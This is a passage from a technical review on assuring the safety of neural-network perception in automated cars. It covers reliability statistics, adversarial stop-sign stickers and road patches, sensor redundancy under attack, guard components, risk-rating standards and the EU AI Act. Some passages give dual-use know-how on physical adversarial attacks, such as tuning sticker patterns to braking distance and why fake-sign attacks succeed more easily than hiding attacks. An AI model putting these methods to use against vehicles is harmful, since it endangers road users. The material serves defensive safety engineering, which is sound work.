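The bound also assumes that neither the classifier nor its surroundings change. Retraining the network produces a different classifier, and the old test record doesn't automatically apply to it. Even an unchanged network can become less reliable if its operational profile drifts.

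As with wrongly assumed noise, the pfd can grow at most $k$-fold if no input becomes more than $k$ times as likely. When snowy signs went from 0.1% to 5% of encounters in the Stop-sign example, $k$ was 50. To guarantee a pfd below 1 in 10,000 after such a change, the engineer would have to show a pfd below 1 in 500,000 before it. Testing alone would take about 1.5 million failure-free demands instead of 29,956. The 2020 framework calls changes to the profile a major challenge for any argument from use in the field. It proposes monitoring the assumptions while the system runs, which can reveal drift but cannot make the old tests valid for the new conditions.

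### Searching for counter-arguments

Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* is a method of building safety cases that requires developers to search explicitly for reasons why a claim might be false. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) explains that the safety case records these reasons as *defeaters*. The developers must answer each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. They aim for a conclusion that no credible new information would overturn.

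One defeater for the claim of 95.7% confidence would be that the test equipment misses failures. Engineers could check this by planting known failures among the demands. Another would be that all the demands came from one sunny week. Engineers could compare that week with weather records for the car's routes. Such checks can justify better inputs to the calculation. If they reduced the assessor's belief in repeating outcomes from 1% to 0.1%, the confidence after 100,000 failure-free demands would rise from 97.1% to 99.7%.

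Assurance 2.0 does not specify how far a particular check should reduce that belief, though, and Chen and colleagues list measuring confidence among its unsolved problems. They also note that it has no standard way to ensure that all the relevant arguments are present. Their remedy is a template that covers people, machines, methods, materials, measurements and the environment at the requirements, testing and post-release stages. The template makes omissions less likely, but it cannot prove that nobody has missed a defeater.

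### Attackers who have not yet tried

Failure-free operation is weak evidence of safety against deliberate attacks, because the record contains only inputs that people and weather happened to produce. Littlewood and Strigini warned that reliability always refers to a particular environment, and that no available method could use tests in one environment to predict reliability in another. An attacker deliberately creates a new environment, where a sticker pattern that almost never occurs by chance can become common. This makes $k$ far too large for the bound to be useful.

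Suppose a fleet of cars has read ten million Stop signs without an error. If the readings are independent and conditions stay the same, this gives 95% confidence that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 1 in 3 million. But stickers like those of Eykholt and colleagues would work just as well against these cars as against new ones with the same classifier. An attacker could also reuse a successful pattern on every car in the fleet, so failures would come in clusters.

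A record with no successful attacks could mean that attackers tried and failed, or that nobody tried. The operator would have to detect and log failed attempts to know which, but a car that correctly reads a sign with stickers on it may record nothing unusual. Evidence about attacks therefore has to come mainly from testers who run adaptive attacks on the system.

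## When does a fooled component make the whole system dangerous?

A wrong label from a network endangers people only if the rest of the system acts on it. In simulated tests, stickers hid a Stop sign from a detector in most video frames, but the car often stopped anyway because it needed to recognise the sign in only a few frames. Attacks designed around the car's braking distance usually succeeded. A backup component reduces the danger from accidental errors, but it helps much less if one input can fool both components.

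### Defence in depth

A road-sign classifier that is harmless in a photo-sorting program is dangerous in a car. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, therefore treat safety as a property of a whole system in a particular environment. They point out that the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and assesses software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. They also report that no modern aircraft accident has come from failing to check the software against its safety requirements. The fault lay in the requirements, which had missed or underestimated a hazard. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the developers had not dealt with the failure of a single airflow-angle sensor.

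Civil aviation requires *defence in depth*, which includes the rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophe. Bloomfield and Rushby think that learned components make this more important. Engineers trust ordinary software because they understand how it works, but nobody yet understands a trained network in that detail. The remaining evidence comes from random tests, attacks by testers and robustness checks, which in their view give very low confidence. They recommend a *guard*, a separate component that checks the network's behaviour while the system runs and intervenes if necessary. They argue against relying on adjustments to the network itself, because the network would then be its own safeguard. A guard can be much simpler than the thing it protects. In a nuclear plant, for instance, a few measurements of temperature, pressure and flow are enough to monitor the core.

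*Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) applies the idea to a car. A neural network can run the cruise control if a separate function prevents collisions, using simple rules and radar or lidar (a laser range finder). If the network drives too close to another car, the separate function brakes. The passengers get a jerky ride, but this is a reliability problem and needs less rigorous evidence than a safety problem. Where no such function exists, a monitor can hand control from the network to older, conventional software. The developer must then show that the monitor reacts in time, that the older software can keep the car safe from that point on, and that neither the network nor the monitor can interfere with the older software.

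A guard works better for collisions than for Stop signs. Radar can detect a lorry but cannot read a sign, so the guard would need a reliable map of every Stop sign or a second vision system. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, concede that perception is difficult to provide without AI and that the guard may therefore contain a neural network too.

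A developer can also state exactly what the rest of the system needs from the network. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) divides the requirement that a car stop within three seconds of a traffic light turning red into two contracts. The brakes and the vehicle must stop the car within three seconds whenever the network outputs red. The network must output red for every image of a red light within certain regions of the input space, where a verifier has proved its answers correct. If both contracts hold, the car meets the requirement in those regions, and developers can analyse the network and the brakes separately. The contracts can also allow for harmless errors, such as labelling a green light yellow.

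A guard has to take a fail-safe action, such as slowing down, when an input falls outside the proved regions. For a drone's collision-avoidance networks, which have only five inputs, the team proved 125 regions completely safe and another 52 safe against particular wrong answers. Such regions would cover very few of the images a car's camera can take, so the guard would probably intervene almost constantly.

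### From a wrong label to a lost safe distance

Dong and colleagues traced the consequences of a single misclassification for their simulated underwater vehicle. They began with the requirements of its mission. It must recognise every asset it has to inspect, avoid collisions, keep a minimum distance from each asset, and dock safely. They then carried out a *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry in which experts go through the connections in a system and ask what would happen if, for example, the data were late, wrong or missing. For a wrong value on the connection from the object detector to the path planner, they recorded:

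- Cause: misclassification.
- Consequences: erratic navigation, an unsafe distance to assets, a collision or a failed inspection.
- Mitigations: acoustic guidance, a minimum classifier reliability for critical objects, and keeping the maximum safe distance when the vehicle is uncertain.

Next they turned this entry into a chain of events from a misclassified asset through three intermediate events to the loss of a safe distance. Several such chains together make a *fault tree*, with the unwanted outcome at the top and basic events, such as a misclassification or a failed propeller, at the bottom. If any one of several events can cause the next (an OR gate), their probabilities roughly add up, provided the probabilities are small. If all of them must happen (an AND gate), their probabilities multiply, provided the events are independent.

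Engineers can also start from a target for the whole system and divide it among the components. Suppose the vehicle may lose its safe distance on at most one inspection in 10,000, and that faulty thruster control, faulty localisation, or a misclassification that the acoustic guidance fails to correct can each cause this. The engineers allow 4 in 100,000 each for control and localisation, which leaves 2 in 100,000 for uncorrected misclassification. If the acoustic guidance fails to correct one misclassification in 100, the system can tolerate a dangerous misclassification on one inspection in 500. With 20 assets per inspection, the classifier may misread at most one asset in 10,000, or one in a million without the acoustic guidance.

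The engineer then compares this limit with an estimate of the classifier's failure probability, such as one from the cell model. If the estimate exceeds the limit, the engineer retrains the network or changes the design.

The target itself is harder to justify. Dong and colleagues list several principles from existing regulation, such as the French railway law that requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. For the underwater vehicle, they suggest a comparison with human divers and the operators of remotely controlled robots. They warn that there may be too little data on how often these people fail, and they urge the industry to collect it. Until it does, the target is a guess, and every limit further down the tree depends on it.

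The multiplication also assumes that the camera and the acoustic guidance fail independently. If silt from the seabed disabled both on one inspection in 10,000, this alone would account for all the failures the target allows.

### Two channels and one attacker

Two independent channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands fail together once in a million. If each channel fails with probability $p$ and their failures have a correlation of $\rho$, then

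$$P(\text{both fail}) = p^2 + \rho\, p(1-p).$$

If each channel fails with probability $p = 0.001$, a correlation of only 0.01 between their failures raises the probability that both fail from one in a million to eleven in a million. With a correlation of 1, the second channel adds no protection.

Experience with conventional software suggests that some correlation between component failures is normal. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) reports that the gains from using differently designed components are usually well below what independence would predict. Employing separate teams isn't enough, according to *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023), because the teams may make the same design choices. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) tested neural networks that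 viewed three-dimensional digits from different directions, and concluded that we can't assume they fail independently. That result does not directly apply to sensors as different as a camera and a radar. Bloomfield and Rushby think diversity probably makes a system much safer, but adds less to confidence in its safety because the improvement is so hard to quantify.

An attacker can cause both channels to fail at once. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) credits Littlewood and Strigini with extending the theory of redundancy to security in 2004, treating the adversary as the common cause of failure. It also cites work by Biggio, Fumera and Roli on systems that combine several classifiers. If the classifiers share a weakness, an attacker who exploits it can defeat all of them with the effort needed to defeat one.

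For channels $A$ and $B$, the probability that an attack fools both is

$$P(A \text{ fooled}) \times P(B \text{ fooled} \mid A \text{ fooled}).$$

If failures were accidental and independent, the second factor would be 0.001. Under attack, it depends on how often an input designed for one network also fools another. Three published Stop-sign attacks fooled detectors they had not been designed for at rates of 18.9%, 46.1% and 89.8%. If a car used two such detectors on the same camera, an attack that always fooled the first would fool both between 19% and 90% of the time, roughly 200 to 900 times as often as the second detector fails by accident.

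A different type of sensor should help more, because stickers on a sign do not change what a radar receives. But the benefit depends on how the car combines its sensors. *AD²* (2026) tested *end-to-end* driving systems that used several types of sensor. In an end-to-end system, one learned model turns sensor data into driving decisions, so no separate channel can override the camera. An attack on the camera alone made these systems drive worse in simulated traffic.

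### Stop signs in simulation

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether attacks on Stop-sign detectors make a car run the sign. They printed signs with patterns from published attacks and filmed them from the roadway, from 45 to 4 metres away. For each stretch of a few metres, they measured how often a detector found the sign. They then ran a simulated car that detected the sign at those rates. The rest of the car's software was realistic and included a *tracker*, which keeps a record of an object for a while after the detector loses it. They simulated speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs for each setting.

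The five attacks hid the sign in 5.2% to 71.2% of cases, averaged over the distances. Yet none caused a violation at any speed where the car stopped reliably for an unaltered sign. One attack on the detector YOLOv3 shows why. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 metres to stop, and between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found the attacked sign in 90.4% of frames. With one common setting, the tracker drops a sign only after six missed frames in a row. If the misses are independent, the chance that the detector misses any given six frames in a row is less than one in a million.

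The 71.2% figure for a version of Eykholt and colleagues' stickers against the older detector YOLOv2 also overstates the attack's effect. Beyond 20 metres, YOLOv2 never detected even the unaltered sign, but every miss at those distances still counts as a success for the attack in the average. An unaltered sign has an "attack success rate" of 66.4% when calculated the same way, so the stickers added only about five percentage points.

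Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to work best at the distances where missing a sign affects braking. The table shows results for the settings in which the car always stopped for an unaltered sign.

| Attack and detector | Version | Sign missed, average over distances | Violations at 25 mph | At 30 mph | At 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | Original | 71.2% | 0% | – | – |
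| RP2, YOLOv2 | Redesigned | 87.8% | 100% | – | – |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | Original | 53.3% | 0% | 0% | – |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | Redesigned | 70.4% | 40% | 100% | – |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | Original | 41.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | Redesigned | 62.3% | 10% | 80% | 100% |

(The 10% figure is for a version with a further modification.)

The average miss rate is a poor guide to the danger. One attack with a 71.2% miss rate caused no violations, while another with 70.4% made the car run the sign in every trial at 30 mph. The outcome depended on whether the detector missed the sign before the car had to brake.

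The zeros are also limited evidence of safety. Ten runs without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. When the simulated car braked more gently, at 3.4 metres per second squared, the original attack on YOLOv5 caused violations in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. A wet road would also lengthen the braking distance. The simulation drops each detection independently, but real misses may come in clusters, for instance when the sun strikes the sign at a particular angle, and this would cause the tracker to lose the sign more often.

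For pedestrians, the attack was dangerous even before it was redesigned. A T-shirt with the original adversarial pattern led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs, averaged over three detectors and three speeds. The redesigned version led to collisions in 82%. These figures may include collisions that would have happened without the T-shirt.

### Stop signs in commercial cars

Much of the same team later tested real cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024). *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had reported that adversarial signs consistently fooled one commercial system on the road, and the team wanted to know whether such results were typical. They borrowed or rented four recent car models from popular brands and drove them past altered Stop and speed-limit signs on the roof of a car park.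 The attacker had no access to the cars' software, so the team designed each pattern against a public detector. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign to the driver when it should have.

Of 30 combinations of attack, public detector, car and sign, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two succeeded in all three, both against the Stop-sign function of the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when an attack was used on a detector it had not been designed for.

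The published rates were misleading in both directions. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed against every car, while the one with the lowest, 18.9%, fooled one car in all three runs. But with only three runs, three successes are compatible with a true rate as low as 37%, and three failures with a true rate as high as 63%.

The team thinks that the cars' memory may explain much of the difference. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still remembered the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. To make the car see a sign that isn't there, it has to succeed only once. If the car has $n$ independent chances to detect a sign and the attack succeeds at each with probability $s$, the overall success rates are

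$$P(\text{hide}) = s^n, \qquad P(\text{fake}) = 1 - (1-s)^n.$$

With $s = 0.5$ and ten chances, hiding a real sign works about once in 1,000 attempts, while a fake sign works 99.9% of the time. Under a measure that takes memory into account, the success rates of some attacks fell from a published 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the detector.

Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that two attacks fooled had it. Memory also creates a safety risk, because accidental errors persist too. If a detector has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting a Stop sign that isn't there each time it checks, a car that checks ten times and remembers any detection will react to a phantom sign about 1% of the time, and might brake unexpectedly.

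The tests took place at 5 mph for safety. At that speed, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign, compared with less than four at 30 mph. A faster car has fewer chances to detect the sign, so hiding attacks may work better on a real road than they did in the car park. The experiment also measured only what the cars displayed, not whether they stopped.

### Attacks on steering and planning

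A car needs to recognise a Stop sign only once, but it has to steer continuously, so a tracker that keeps detected objects in memory does not prevent steering errors. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work by Sato and colleagues in which patches on the road surface made cars with automated lane-centring leave their lane before a driver could react.

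*Off the Rails* (2026) attacked four end-to-end driving planners on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. On one recording, a physical patch counted as a successful attack on all four planners. For the two it affected most, the collision rate doubled from 16.7% to 33.3%. A patch with a random texture also counted as fully successful against one planner, although it changed no planner's collision rate. Over a larger set of recordings, the collision rate was 13.6% with the physical patch and 38.4% when the attacker could alter the pixels of each frame directly. Using the pixel-level figure to estimate the danger of a physical attack would therefore overestimate it almost threefold.

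These planners also collide without an attack, so a fair test has to subtract the errors they would have made anyway. *ReasonBreak* (2026) does this for simulated drives in which the system's actions affect what it sees next. It compares each attacked drive with a normal one and counts the attack as successful only if the extra deviation stays above a threshold for a minimum number of steps. This rule excludes brief noise but still counts small errors that build up.

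End-to-end systems also make it harder to divide a safety target among components, because they may have no separate detector or planner to which an engineer could assign a limit. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), the public evidence for these systems' safety consists mostly of benchmark scores, and practical systems will probably need something outside the learned planner to monitor or constrain it.

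### Safety cases for cars that take instructions

*Vision-language-action* (VLA) models take camera images and spoken or written instructions, and produce driving actions and an explanation in words. The instructions create a new hazard, because a passenger might tell the car to reverse while somebody is standing behind it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) offers two reusable templates for the safety argument, one to support the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one to support the claim that it accepts safe ones.

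They derived the templates from a *hazard analysis and risk assessment* (HARA), the car industry's standard procedure for rating accident hazards by severity, likelihood and controllability. They applied it to SimLingo, a VLA system that drives in a simulator using a camera as its sensor. They listed five functions, such as processing the camera image properly and rejecting dangerous instructions, and asked what would happen if these failed in each of nine situations, including changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. The standard procedure considers only hazards, so they added a list of safe instructions and their expected results, because otherwise a car that refused every instruction would pass.

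The templates do not yet cover attacks. Yu and colleagues leave adversarial instructions and contradictions between visual and text input to future work. This is a serious gap because whether an instruction is safe depends on the surroundings, and SimLingo gets information about its surroundings only from the camera. If an adversarial T-shirt hides a pedestrian, the system may accept an instruction to drive on and then may fail to brake for the same reason. A fault tree that treated these two failures as independent would multiply their probabilities and greatly understate the risk.

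## Can an attack be given a probability?

Engineers can estimate how likely an attack is to succeed once somebody tries it, but they cannot reliably predict how often people will try. The car industry therefore rates attacks by how easy they are, while it rates accidental hazards partly by how often the dangerous situation arises. Ease and frequency are different quantities, so adding the two ratings does not give a meaningful risk. A safety case can instead give the risk if an attack takes place, or the number of attacks the system could tolerate.

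### Exposure and feasibility

HARA, the procedure for rating accident hazards, comes from ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety. Engineers rate each hazardous event for severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E0 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3). Together these ratings determine an *automotive safety integrity level* (ASIL), from A to D, the strictest. Suppose a driverless car fails to see a lorry ahead on a motorway. A crash could kill somebody (S3), the car spends more than a tenth of its time in motorway traffic (E4), and nobody can take over (C3), so the event gets ASIL D. Exposure is a rough frequency, so if the car spent only 1% to 10% of its time in motorway traffic, the exposure rating would drop to E3 and the level to C.

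For attacks, engineers use the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) from a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434. As *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) describes, they list what needs protecting and the paths by which an attacker could compromise it. They rate the impact from negligible to severe and the feasibility of each path from very low to high, then combine the two into a risk value from 1 to 5. *ISO/SAE 21434 software certification for automotive cybersecurity*, by the tool vendor LDRA, explains that the safety part of the impact rating takes its definitions from ISO 26262. TARA and HARA therefore measure injuries on the same scale, but HARA has no equivalent of the feasibility rating.

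The standard leaves the method of rating feasibility open and gives three examples. The most detailed one adds up points for five factors:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the component | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
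| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

A total of up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

None of the five factors covers the attacker's motive or the number of attackers. An attack that lets thieves unlock parked cars and one that makes a stranger's car crash could both score 10 points, but far more people would profit from the first. An exposure rating of E3 means a situation takes up 1% to 10% of driving time, but a medium feasibility rating doesn't correspond to any range for how many cars or signs people will attack.

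A planned companion specification, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, keeps this approach. According to HORIBA MIRA's *Global Platform Update on ISO SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025), the specification introduces a *targeted attack feasibility*, the rating an attack should have once protective measures are in place. Like a safety integrity level, it gives developers a target, but the target is a grade of difficulty, not a failure probability.

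### A sticker on a lorry

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) combines HARA and TARA into one procedure for the camera-based perception of highly automated cars. Both analyses use the same description of the system. The procedure then identifies hazards and threats in parallel and rates them separately. HARA produces safety goals, and TARA produces decisions about how to treat each threat. The paper applies the procedure to five weaknesses of deep networks, including lack of robustness.

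In one of their threat scenarios, somebody puts an adversarial sticker on a vehicle, and the network in a following car detects an empty road. They rate the impact high because the car could crash, the feasibility medium because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle, and the risk high. They propose adversarial training and measures to make the network robust to physical attacks. In the HARA, they give unsafe behaviour caused by crafted inputs the worst controllability rating, C3, because a car at automation level 4 or above has no driver to fall back on.

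The medium feasibility rating depends on what attackers know. The table gives the sticker's scores on the five factors at three stages. The scores assume that the attacker needs only a printer and brief access to a parked lorry. The risk value assumes a severe impact and is taken from the standard's example matrix.

| Stage | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Feasibility | Risk value |
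|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a pattern takes an expert up to six months | 17 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 27 | Very low | 2 |
| Better methods cut this to a month | 4 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 14 | Medium | 4 |
| Somebody posts a working pattern online | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | High | 5 |

The car is the same in all three rows. Breier and Hou found the same instability with attacks on vehicle electronics. They found that an attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to disturb a chip while the chip checks its software could receive any of the four feasibility ratings, depending on who attacks and how much others have already published.

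The other two example methods have the opposite fault. One rates an attack path only by the access it needs, with network access rated high, adjacent medium, local low and physical very low. The other uses part of a common scoring system for software vulnerabilities. A physical attack can score at most $8.22 \times 0.20 \times 0.556 = 0.91$, and any score up to 1.05 counts as very low. Both methods therefore rate every attack that needs physical access as very low, however badly the component is protected. An analyst who classed the sticker attack as needing physical access would give it a risk value of 2. But the attacker doesn't touch the victim's car, so another analyst could reasonably call the access adjacent, which gives medium feasibility and a risk value of 4.

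Pavlitska and colleagues' table also shows how easily frequency can influence a feasibility rating. They give a medium rating to the threat that an unfamiliar object makes the network fail, because such an object is a "rare input". Rarity is a good reason for a low exposure rating in HARA, but it doesn't hinder an attacker, who can build an unfamiliar object and put it on the road. They acknowledge that all their ratings are their own judgement and do not come from incident data or a panel of experts.

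Where several paths lead to the same result, the standard suggests using the rating of the easiest. Putting a bag over a Stop sign, an attack described by Gilmer and colleagues, takes minutes and no expertise, so it scores about 1 point and its feasibility is high. Making the classifier more robust to stickers therefore leaves the rating for "the car misses a Stop sign" unchanged. It would make more difference for the lorry, because an attacker can't cover a lorry on a motorway with a bag.

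Breier and Hou add a rule for attacks on hardware that would also suit neural networks. A component gets no credit for resisting an attack until the required evidence, such as a test, exists. For a classifier, that evidence could be a failed adaptive attack rather than a statement that the developers used adversarial training.

### Robustness in the safety standards

The standards for cars and for AI in general treat robustness to small changes mainly as a safety property. Most leave deliberate attacks to separate security documents.

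| Document | Subject | Treatment of adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Faults in vehicle electronics and software | None specific to neural networks |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards that arise without any fault, for example from the limits of a sensor or a learned component | Robustness counts as one of these limits |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Safety of AI in road vehicles | Robustness is a safety-related property, with testing among the recommended measures |
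| UL 4600 (2022) | Safety cases for autonomous products | Names vulnerability to adversarial inputs as a problem that the safety case must address |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) | AI in safety functions in any industry | Lists robustness among the properties of camera perception |
| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) | Cybersecurity of road vehicles | Covers attacks through TARA, with no method specific to neural networks |

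The comparison comes mostly from Pavlitska and colleagues, who conclude that none of these documents fully covers the weaknesses of deep networks. *Road vehicles* (ISO, 2024), better known as ISO/PAS 8800, comes closest on the safety side. According to its introduction, it extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI, but the range of applications is too wide for detailed requirements. It therefore concentrates on how to build a safety argument for each project. None of its 15 clauses is about security, and it leaves hazard and risk analysis to the work on the whole vehicle.

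*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already divided the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for the AI component. Existing standards don't provide that division for level 3 cars, which drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. A developer who follows ISO/PAS 8800 will therefore test the network's robustness without learning from the standard how robust the network must be.

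TR 5469 is a technical report and gives only guidance. It sorts AI technologies into classes, and the existing safety standards are enough for the simplest class. A separate draft, ISO/IEC 27090, covers security threats to AI systems, according to *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a survey of the standards.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page covers accidents and attacks in separate paragraphs. Paragraph 4 requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and suggests backups and fail-safe plans. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorised people who try to alter the system's behaviour, and lists adversarial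 examples and data poisoning among the AI-specific weaknesses that developers must address where appropriate.

For a road-sign classifier, snow would come under paragraph 4 and stickers under paragraph 5. This matches Lin and colleagues' distinction by intent. Neither paragraph specifies a permitted failure rate, perturbation size or attacker strength. Developers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but Article 15 does not require them to state its robustness. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring both. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems in the provisions on robustness and on cybersecurity.

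Article 15 does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because standards and national authorities were not ready. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. The general starting date had been 2 August 2026.

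Even then, Article 15 will reach cars only indirectly. The Act lists the vehicle laws in Section B of Annex I. For high-risk AI in products covered by that section, the amended Act applies only its classification rule, an article on testing in real conditions, and its closing articles. Some of the closing articles amend the sector laws, and the Act's full title, as given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists the two main vehicle regulations, 2018/858 and 2019/2144, among them. When the Commission writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components, it must take the Act's requirements into account, including Article 15. Until it does, a carmaker has no direct duty under Article 15 to test for adversarial examples.

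The 2026 amendment also moved machinery, which includes many industrial robots, into Section B. The Commission must write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules that must apply by 2 August 2028.

Under another new provision, a high-risk AI system that meets certain conditions under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The provision does not cover the robustness requirements, so evidence about attacks using stickers and evidence about snow could go through different assessments.

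Carmakers already have a duty to consider attacks in general. Breier and Hou explain that United Nations Regulation No. 155 requires a cybersecurity management system and a risk assessment of the vehicle before the vehicle can be approved.

### Effort instead of time

Reliability engineers measure how long a system runs before it fails. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) asked whether security could have a similar measure. In their analogy, a security breach corresponds to a failure and a vulnerability to a fault. Time is a poor measure of security because a system that nobody attacks can run for ever without a breach, so they proposed measuring the *effort* that attackers spend, including their money, hours and skill. Attackers can spend some of this effort away from the target, for example by practising on another system.

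Let $E$ be the effort needed for the next breach. The security function is

$$R(e) = P(E > e),$$

the probability that the system withstands an effort of $e$. Suppose that finding a sticker pattern for a particular classifier takes 100 hours of work on average, and that the chance of success in the next hour is always the same. Then $R(e) = \exp(-e/100)$. The classifier withstands 10 hours of work with a probability of about 90%, and 500 hours with a probability of 0.7%.

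The probability of a breach within a year also depends on how much effort attackers spend in that year. It is 9.5% if they spend 10 hours and 99.3% if they spend 500. Littlewood and colleagues left yearly effort out of their model because they thought it was hard to determine and depended on the application. They also considered resistance to a given effort a more natural property of the system.

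Their analogy depends on how the chance of success changes as an attack proceeds. Accidental failures often occur at a roughly constant rate, which gives the exponential formula above. Attackers may speed up or slow down:

- Somebody who guesses one of 1,000 equally likely passwords, without repeating any, has a 0.1% chance on the first guess. After 900 failures the chance has risen to 1%, and after 999 it is 100%.
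- Somebody who tries the most promising ideas first has a falling chance of success as the good ideas run out.

Littlewood and colleagues suggest that these two tendencies might cancel out, which could make the exponential formula a reasonable approximation, but they had no data to show this. They also ask whether $R(e)$ must fall to zero as the effort grows. For some attacks it need not. For example, if a valid proof shows that no image in a perturbation ball fools a classifier, no amount of effort will find one there, though the attacker can still look outside the ball.

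### Attackers learn, choose and share

The main objection to such probabilities, made by Qi and colleagues, is that attackers adapt. Littlewood and colleagues had already raised much of this objection against their own proposal. They accept that security will never have a fixed operational profile, because attackers drop methods that fail and invent methods that nobody had imagined.

The exponential formula also doesn't account for attackers sharing their work. Under the formula, ten people who each spend 10 hours are as dangerous as one person who spends 100. But ten people who all try the same published attack achieve no more than one of them would, while ten who divide the work and exchange notes could do better than a single person. After a first success, later breaches may need hardly any effort. If the first sticker pattern takes 100 hours to find and each copy takes six minutes to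 print and apply, the average over 1,000 attacks is about 12 minutes per attack. That average reflects neither the difficulty of finding a pattern nor the danger once somebody has found one.

According to Breier and Hou, smart card testers give an attack one rating for developing it and showing that it works, and another for repeating it on a second card. ISO/SAE 21434 does not separate the two. Breier and Hou also cite Schröder and Breier's study of machine-learning models in automated driving, which concluded that a single value cannot express the attacker's effort.

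Littlewood and colleagues reply that nature also produces inputs that designers did not foresee, and that a system's owner may see little difference between these and an attack. They treat probability as a statement of somebody's belief, so the owner and the attacker can hold different probabilities for the same breach without either being wrong. They proposed experiments with "tame" attackers. *Towards operational measures of computer security* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995) described two such experiments, which examined the problems of measuring effort and reward.

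The objection is strongest against predictions of how often attacks will occur. It is weaker against a statement such as "an expert with full access and a month to work has a 30% chance of fooling this classifier", which doesn't depend on how many such experts will attempt an attack. But such a statement also goes out of date when somebody publishes a better attack method, so it needs a date as well as a threat model.

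### Three factors in the risk of an attack

Separating the frequency of attacks from their success gives a simple formula for the risk of harm from one kind of attack:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{attack}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attack}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{success}).$$

Suppose a fleet of cars passes 100 million Stop signs a year, and one in 10 million of these encounters is with a sign that carries adversarial stickers. The fleet then faces ten attacks a year. If 85% of them fool the car and 1% of the fooled cars crash, the fleet can expect 0.085 crashes a year, or about one every 12 years. This assumes that only a successful attack does harm.

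Robustness tests help estimate only $P(\text{success} \mid \text{attack})$, and only for the threat model that the testers used. As with the worst-case error, attacks give a lower limit on this probability and proofs give an upper one. Whole-vehicle tests, such as simulated drives past altered signs, help estimate $P(\text{harm} \mid \text{success})$. Neither kind of test helps estimate $P(\text{attack})$, the factor that can change the most. If somebody publishes the pattern and stickered signs become 1,000 times as common, the fleet can expect 85 crashes a year, and still more than 40 if training halves the attack's success rate.

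The factors also influence each other. An attacker who wants a crash will choose a junction with fast cross traffic, so a crash rate from randomly chosen junctions is too low. If stickers seldom work, fewer people may try them, but some may switch to an easier method instead. An engineer should therefore estimate the chance of harm at the junctions an attacker would pick, and repeat the calculation for each method of attack.

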